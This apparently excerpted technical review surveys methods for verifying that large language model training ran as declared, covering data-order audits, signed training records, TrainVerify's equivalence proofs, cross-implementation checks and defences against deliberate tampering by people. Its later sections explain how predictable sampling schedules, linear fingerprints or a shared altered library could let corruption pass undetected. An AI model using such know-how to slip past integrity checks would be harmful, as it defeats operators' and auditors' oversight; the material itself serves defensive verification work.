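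To test whether the model followed that order, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model temporarily overfits to text it has just read. For a document d and weights W, they define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on validation data − loss on d

Suppose the validation loss stays at 3.2 between two checkpoints, while the loss on document d falls from 3.2 to 3.1. M, the validation loss minus the loss on d, then rises from 0 to 0.1, which suggests that the model was trained on d in that interval. M is noisy for a single document, so the test averages it over many. If a faulty index skips much of the data planned for an interval, the average M for the skipped documents does not rise as expected.

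Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They simulated runs that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in an interval, and the test distinguished these from a complete run. Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% of the computation used for training. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about 490 million tokens) apart, so the test can't locate an error more precisely than that, and a few skipped documents would go unnoticed.

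The test also can't find undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. Retraining an interval from its starting checkpoint can expose the extra data, but this takes much more computation, and the auditor may not pick the right interval. Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions and does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data are unknown in advance.

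Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that a finished model still carries traces of the order of its training data. They correlated the likelihood a model gives to each training example with the example's position in the run. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The method is meant to show that one model descends from another, but an operator could also use it to check a data log. A missing correlation would suggest that the model did not read the data in the logged order. This check would probably miss a single skipped file.

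The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records the data during training instead of inferring them afterwards. At each step, it adds a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state to a signed chain. It then replays a random 1% of the steps. If 300 steps contain an undeclared change, the chance of replaying at least one of them is about 95%. The system slowed training of a two-billion-parameter model on two GPUs by at most 19%. Liu and Sharma report that it reliably detected added data, while the method of Choi and colleagues did not.

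This replay runs the same compiled program on the same recorded batch, so a bug in the program or an error in the source file gives the same result both times. The chain can prove that training used a certain batch, but an engineer must still check whether it was the right one. *SciCheck* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026) also commit to a record with Merkle trees and then repeat randomly chosen parts of training, so they have the same limit.

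Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let a developer prove how a model was trained without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such proofs as substantially harder for training than for running a finished model. *ZKPROV* (2025) has the narrower aim of linking a model's answers to an authorized dataset, and its implementation covers fine-tuning.

### Shared code and configuration

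A wrong setting on one rank can be easier to find than the same wrong setting on all ranks. If one replica uses a learning rate of 0.003 while the others use 0.0003, their weights differ after the first update under plain data parallelism. Under ZeRO-1, the weights still match because every rank copies each slice of the weights from the rank that updates it. Comparing a hash of the configuration across ranks at startup finds the error in both cases, but only if the ranks hash the settings they loaded.

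The hashes also match if every rank uses 0.003. The signed records in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* also cover the code version, configuration, software environment and a hash of the random seeds. An engineer can use them to confirm that the job ran the reviewed code and settings but, as with data, this does not show that those were correct.

Bugs in shared code can take a long time to find. Lu and colleagues describe a loss-scaling bug in Megatron-LM that developers and users discussed for months before they identified the cause.

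### What TrainVerify proves

TrainVerify, the system that Lu and colleagues built, checks the plan that divides a model among GPUs. Engineers usually write a model as if it ran on one device. A framework then splits the tensors, assigns the pieces to GPUs and adds the communication between them. TrainVerify proves that the divided version gives the same results as the original for every possible input. It works as follows:

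1. TrainVerify represents both versions as graphs of operations and records how the pieces of each tensor fit together.
2. It replaces the numbers with symbols, so that each result becomes a formula.
3. It divides the graphs into short matching stages and shrinks the tensors in each stage.
4. Z3, an automated theorem prover, checks that matching inputs always lead to matching outputs. If they don't, TrainVerify reports a counterexample.

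Suppose the original model computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. In the divided version, each of two GPUs computes one product, and an all-reduce adds them. If the plan leaves out the all-reduce, the first GPU continues with only a₁b₁. With a₁ = b₁ = 0 and a₂ = b₂ = 1, it gets 0 where the original model gets 1, which proves that the versions differ. All 64 replicas in a run would leave out the same all-reduce, so they would still agree with each other.

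TrainVerify shrinks the tensors to make the proof feasible. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so it doesn't need to examine billions of them. It keeps at least two terms in each sum, because a sum of one term has no addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small tensors also holds at full size.

They verified plans for these models on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 TB of memory:

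| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

Lu and colleagues also reproduced 14 real bugs in plans for Llama 3 8B, and TrainVerify detected each one within a minute. They chose the bugs from categories that the method covers, so the result doesn't measure its detection rate for training bugs in general.

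TrainVerify also found new faults in nnScaler. One allowed a plan to split a sequence among GPUs without splitting the table of token positions to match, so each GPU treated its part as the start of the text. All replicas would have made this mistake, and the model could still have trained.

TrainVerify's proof covers the plan, including the backward pass and the gradient norm calculation, but not the kernels, communication libraries or hardware that carry it out. It also leaves out memory buffers and uses exact arithmetic, so it can't find rounding problems. TrainVerify supports only stage 1 of ZeRO and treats the optimizer as a simple local update, so it would miss a mistake in Adam's formula. It assumes that the two versions start with matching inputs, which may not be true if the data loader is faulty.

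The single-device model has to be correct too. TrainVerify gets both the single-device and divided versions from nnScaler, so if nnScaler misreads the model's code, both can contain the same error. In addition, nnScaler calculates the gradient norm outside its graph, and Lu and colleagues add equivalent operations by hand. The proof covers those added operations, so it would miss a gradient norm bug that exists only in the code that runs.

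TrainVerify needs a graph showing how the tensors fit together, so it does not work directly with Megatron-LM, which has no ready-made one. TrainCheck does not need this graph because it looks for broken rules while a program runs, but it does not prove that the program is correct.

### Comparing with an independent implementation

Comparing training runs with those of a second implementation can expose errors in the model code and kernels that TrainVerify assumes are correct. MindSpore describes a comparison between its own training library on Huawei's chips and Megatron-LM on NVIDIA's. The engineer gives both programs equivalent settings, the same dataset and the same initial weights, then compares the loss, learning rate and gradient norm.

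Even correct programs can report different values. For a mixture-of-experts model, MindSpore's reported loss includes an auxiliary term that balances the load between experts, while the corresponding value in Megatron-LM's log includes only the language-model loss. Default number formats can also differ. MindSpore accumulates gradients in 32-bit precision by default, while Megatron-LM offers this as an option.

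MindSpore gives no numerical limit for an acceptable difference, and setting one is hard. Lu and colleagues point out that values drift between implementations even without a bug. As with checksums, a tolerance wide enough for this drift can hide a real error. The drift also grows during training because each program continues from slightly different weights.

It is therefore better to compare the two programs on a single step from identical weights, then repeat the comparison at higher precision. Suppose their losses differ by 0.003 in bfloat16. If the difference falls to 0.0000001 when both use 32-bit arithmetic, it probably came from rounding. If it stays at 0.003, the programs are probably calculating different things. However, the 32-bit run may use different kernels, so it can't rule out a bug in the bfloat16 ones. Comparing the output and gradient of every layer can show where the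 difference begins.

This test is practical only for a small model or a few layers, because a large model doesn't fit on one device. Lu and colleagues warn that small tests can miss bugs that appear only at full scale. TrainVerify can check the full-scale plan, so it complements this test.

The second implementation also has to be independent in the part being tested. In MindSpore's procedure, both programs read the same tokenized files, and Megatron-LM starts from weights MindSpore generated. A mistake in tokenization or the initial weights therefore affects both programs. To test for such mistakes, the second program would have to tokenize the raw text itself, and an engineer would have to check the initial weights against the distribution the model's design specifies.

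## Do the checks still work when the corruption is deliberate?

Some checks still work against deliberate corruption, provided that whoever makes the change can't also control the copies, the fingerprints or the choice of what to check. Hardware defects normally meet this condition, because a worn-out circuit has no connection to how the training program compares its results. An attacker or employee who can change the training software may also be able to control one or more of these, so the operator has to design the system to prevent that.

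### Copies that one change can't reach

Comparing replicas works on hardware faults because two chips rarely produce the same error. The AEGIS results from ByteDance imply about one incident per two million GPU-hours. If incidents are independent, the chance that two given GPUs both have one in the same hour is about 1 in 4 trillion, and the two errors would also have to be identical for a comparison to miss them. Zheng and colleagues rely on defects being rare and independent.

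A change to shared software, such as one altered library, can give every rank the same wrong result without requiring separate faults to coincide. In that case, 64 matching copies are no better evidence that the result is correct than one copy.

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 built to make precision engineering and physics software produce wrong results. Because the malware could also spread across a network, SentinelLABS concludes that its makers wanted the machines in a facility to produce the same errors. Checking on a separate system would have exposed those errors. SentinelLABS inferred this purpose from the code, and no confirmed incident is known.

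A reference system counts as separate only if a change that corrupts the training cluster can't also reach it. Replaying a step on the other half of the cluster doesn't qualify, because both halves usually run the same software. A better reference machine would run software built separately, from reviewed source code, and its administrators would have no access to the training cluster.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents a reference program that runs on a CPU and reproduces, bit for bit, a language model's forward pass as computed on several types of NVIDIA GPU. It copies the order in which the tensor cores add numbers, the way they truncate digits, and the GPU's approximations of functions such as the exponential. If an altered GPU library changed the results, they would therefore no longer match the program's output.

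To predict the rounding, the program needs the GPU model, software versions, number format, tensor-parallel degree and batch size. Cankaya tested it mostly on single blocks of a four-billion-parameter model, plus one complete forward pass. The program does not cover the backward pass, the gradient all-reduce or the optimizer, so it can't yet check a training step.

### Who computes the fingerprint?

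In Megatron's check, each rank hashes its own weights and reports the result. If an attacker controls the rank, the reported hash may not match the weights in its memory. The table compares three ways to avoid relying on that report.

| Source of the fingerprint | What it shows | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Another rank repeats the calculation | Whether the result is right for the given inputs | That nobody controls both ranks |
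| Protected hardware signs it | Which device computed it, and with which code | The device's design, manufacture and keys |
| Network equipment outside the host records it | What the rank actually sent | That no traffic bypasses the equipment |

Repeating the calculation gives the most direct evidence, but the inputs need protection too. In the optimizer-update scheme described earlier, an attacker who controls the rank that owns a slice can send false inputs to its partner. The partner should therefore compare the weights and running averages with fingerprints that other ranks verified after the previous step, and get the gradient from the ranks that contributed to it.

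Protected hardware runs a small program that computes the fingerprint in isolation from the rest of the machine, then signs it with a key that other software can't read. The signature protects the fingerprint but not the earlier calculation that produced the tensor. If the training program hands over a wrong tensor, the hardware still issues a valid signature for its fingerprint.

The protected device itself is also hard to verify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues of methods for checking how chips are designed and made. The survey concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Engineers can't patch a flaw introduced during design or manufacture once the chip is in use.

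Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a design in which the data centre and an outside auditor don't have to trust the same processor. A gateway between the data centre and the outside world hashes the contents of all traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment transmits, so the data centre can confirm that only hashes reach the auditor and the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered them. The auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility replay the computation.

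The proposal, first published in April 2026, is aimed at requests to finished models rather than training, and Cankaya and colleagues say it still needs empirical validation. It also assumes that no other communication path leaves the building. Its main gap for training is that the gateway can't record the gradients and weights that travel between accelerators inside the data centre. The June version still leaves taps on this internal traffic to forthcoming work.

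Under ZeRO-1, internal taps would capture each new slice of weights during the all-gather. Under plain data parallelism, they would capture only gradients, because ranks never send their weights. Those gradients could still be checked. In the earlier ring example, C receives 0.2 and sends 0.4, so its own contribution is 0.2, and another chip could later repeat C's batch to check that number. Tensor-parallel traffic usually stays within one server, so a tap outside the server would miss it.

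Storing the traffic itself would be impractical, because an all-reduce of 16-bit gradients for a model with 176 billion weights moves about 44 TB per step in the 4,096-GPU example. If training is deterministic, the operator could keep only the hashes and regenerate the traffic from a checkpoint when an auditor asks for it.

### Accidental and chosen collisions

Two different tensors collide if they have the same fingerprint. A simple fingerprint is usually enough to catch accidental errors. If it has 64 well-mixed bits, a random error has about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of causing a collision.

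XOR fingerprints and plain sums don't protect against deliberate corruption, because anyone who knows the formula can work out which changes cancel out. Weighting each value by its position with fixed weights doesn't prevent this, because the formula is still a linear equation they can solve.

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind, and finding two inputs with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. SHA-1, which Megatron's check uses, is weaker. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they chose both files. Finding a second tensor that matches the hash of a healthy replica's existing weights is much harder, and nobody is known to have done it for SHA-1. A new check should still use SHA-256.

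Cryptographic hashes take longer to compute than simple fingerprints. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the weights and Adam state of an eight-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that speed, hashing a rank's 0.5 GB of optimizer state in the 4,096-GPU example would take about 80 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for a simple fingerprint on the accelerator.

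A keyed hash such as HMAC combines a cryptographic hash with a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid fingerprint for an altered tensor. This protects a fingerprint sent over the network, but someone who controls a rank that holds the key can produce a valid fingerprint for any tensor.

A faster alternative is a sum with random multipliers that the checker draws after the tensors are fixed:

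F = Σ rᵢxᵢ mod q

Here xᵢ is the bit pattern of entry i read as a whole number, q is a prime larger than any entry, and each multiplier rᵢ is a random number from 0 to q − 1. If two tensors differ by dᵢ at each position, their fingerprints match only if

Σ rᵢdᵢ = 0 mod q

If the tensors differ at position j, exactly one of the q possible values of rⱼ satisfies the equation, whatever the other multipliers are. The chance of a collision is therefore 1/q, however carefully someone chose the difference. With q = 2⁶¹ − 1, this is less than one in 10¹⁸.

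The guarantee holds only if nobody learns the multipliers before the tensor is fixed. Under ZeRO-1, for example, the ranks could draw the multipliers after the all-gather and then compare fingerprints of the slices they received. A sender could not have designed two different slices to have matching fingerprints, because the multipliers were drawn after it sent them.

Checksums on matrix products and gradient sums need a tolerance for rounding error, even when their multipliers are secret. A deliberate change can fall within that tolerance, just as a small fault can. Only an exact comparison with an independent result can detect changes that small.

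For detecting hardware faults, a hash's speed and ease of combination matter more than its resistance to collisions that an attacker constructs deliberately. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that SDCHunter's hash has this resistance.

### Checking steps at random

Suppose an operator repeats each training step on independent hardware with probability p and decides separately for each step. An altered step escapes selection with probability 1 − p. If k steps are altered, they all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of repeating at least one of them is

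1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The formula gives these chances:

| Altered steps | 0.1% of steps checked | 1% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for faults that do not recur in every replay. The randomness now comes from the operator's choice instead of the fault, so the formula also applies to deliberate changes as long as nobody can predict that choice.

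Cankaya and colleagues write the formula in terms of the number of checks instead. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records barely affects this chance, so a run ten times as long needs about the same number of checks if the same share of its records is false.

Checking on a fixed schedule, such as every hundredth step, doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the schedule, because they can corrupt only the steps it skips. A random schedule has the same weakness if its seed is in a configuration file that many people can read. The operator should therefore choose which steps to check only after the ranks have committed to their results by sending fingerprints of them.

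If an operator and an outside auditor don't trust each other to choose, they can use the coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the random numbers in their gateway. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and XOR them. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other side's number is random and stays secret until both have committed.

The formula also assumes that each step is selected independently. Suppose the operator instead picks one random block of 1,000 consecutive steps from a run of 100,000, which is still 1% of the run. If 100 consecutive steps were altered, the chance that the block includes any of them is only about 1.1%, not 63%.

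Selecting an altered step is not enough if the replay can't expose the change. If a replay exposes it with probability d, the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − pd)ᵏ

With p = 1%, k = 100 and d = 50%, this is 39%. If the reference machine runs the same altered library, d can be zero, in which case extra checks don't help.

Sampling also offers little protection when a few altered steps are enough to do harm, which is why *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) rejects random sampling as a defence. Sampling is more useful against what Cankaya calls a covert adversary, who follows the rules only while detection is likely. Such an adversary might avoid a long series of changes but still risk a single one.

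### Letting a referee repeat one operation

When two parties report different results, a third full run can settle which one is right, but this takes a lot of computation. In Verde, a referee repeats only the first operation on which they disagree. Two companies train the same model for a client, who specifies the initial weights, data and settings. If the hashes of their final results match, the client accepts the result. If not, the dispute proceeds as follows:

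1. Both companies send hashes of the checkpoints they saved during training. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree.
2. The companies repeat the stretch after it with more closely spaced checkpoints, until they have narrowed the disagreement to one training step.
3. They send a hash for every operation in that step, including the backward pass and the optimizer. Each hash covers the operation's inputs and outputs.
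4. The referee finds the first operation whose hashes differ. If the companies disagree about the operation or its inputs, the referee checks them against the client's model and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee runs that operation.

Suppose both companies agree that a weight was 0.50, its gradient 0.1 and the learning rate 0.1, but the first reports a new weight of 0.49 and the second reports 0.59. Under plain gradient descent, the referee calculates 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49, which shows that the second company is wrong.

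With 100 checkpoints per round, a dispute over 100,000 steps narrows to 1,000 steps, then to 10, then to one. Each company repeats about 1,010 steps, or 1% of the run. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Most of the added computation comes from having a second company train the model.

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one company is honest. But if both companies return the same wrong result, no dispute begins, just as replicas that share an error pass a consistency check. If they return two different wrong results, the referee can expose one but accepts the other. Arun and colleagues warn that companies could collude, or have related faults because they use the same data centre.

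Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need for an honest party, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. Proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes for a network with 125 million parameters.

Verde also requires bit-identical results from honest companies, even if they use different GPUs. Otherwise rounding differences could start a dispute and make an honest company look dishonest. Arun and colleagues built a library, RepOps, that performs additions in the same order on different hardware. It increased training time for a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 67% on an A100 GPU and 374% on the smaller T4. ByteDance's deterministic training had almost no slowdown, but it didn't have to match results across different types of GPU.

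RepOps works only on single GPUs and in 32-bit precision, so it doesn't yet support tensor-parallel, pipeline-parallel or sharded training. Extending it would require fixing the order of additions in every all-reduce, as ByteDance already does within its own clusters. The referee's work could still be small. To settle a dispute over one entry of a gradient summed across 64 replicas, the referee would need only 64 numbers and the order in which to add them.

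### Tests with malicious workers

The detection rates in earlier sections come from defective hardware and artificial faults. They are good evidence that the tools work on defects, but they don't show how often the tools would catch a deliberate change, because nobody designed those faults to evade the checks. No published study appears to have tested such tools against a deliberate actor in a frontier-scale run. The tools could still catch a deliberate change, because an exact comparison with an independent result exposes a difference whatever its cause.

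The closest test is by Dolatabadi and colleagues, who study pipeline-parallel training on computers whose owners don't trust one another. Several workers run each stage on different batches. Verifier nodes between the stages track running averages of the activations and gradients, and flag workers whose values deviate too much. Like the comparison between ranks in AEGIS, this check is statistical, so nobody has to repeat the work.

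In experiments with up to 176 workers and models of up to four billion parameters, the method consistently achieved F1 scores above 90%. The F1 score combines the share of malicious workers that are flagged with the share of flagged workers that are malicious. Across more than 75 attack setups, the method missed weak attacks more often than those that raised the validation loss most. All the attacks were meant to disrupt training, so the results give little evidence about whether the method would detect changes that leave the loss normal.

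The method also assumes that the verifier nodes are trustworthy, that fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious, and that honest workers run the first and last layers. Training starts with a warm-up period in which all workers are honest, so that the verifiers can learn the normal range of values. These assumptions may suit a network of separately owned computers. In a single company's cluster, one altered library could affect every worker at a stage, and if it were present during the warm-up, the verifiers would learn the altered values as normal.
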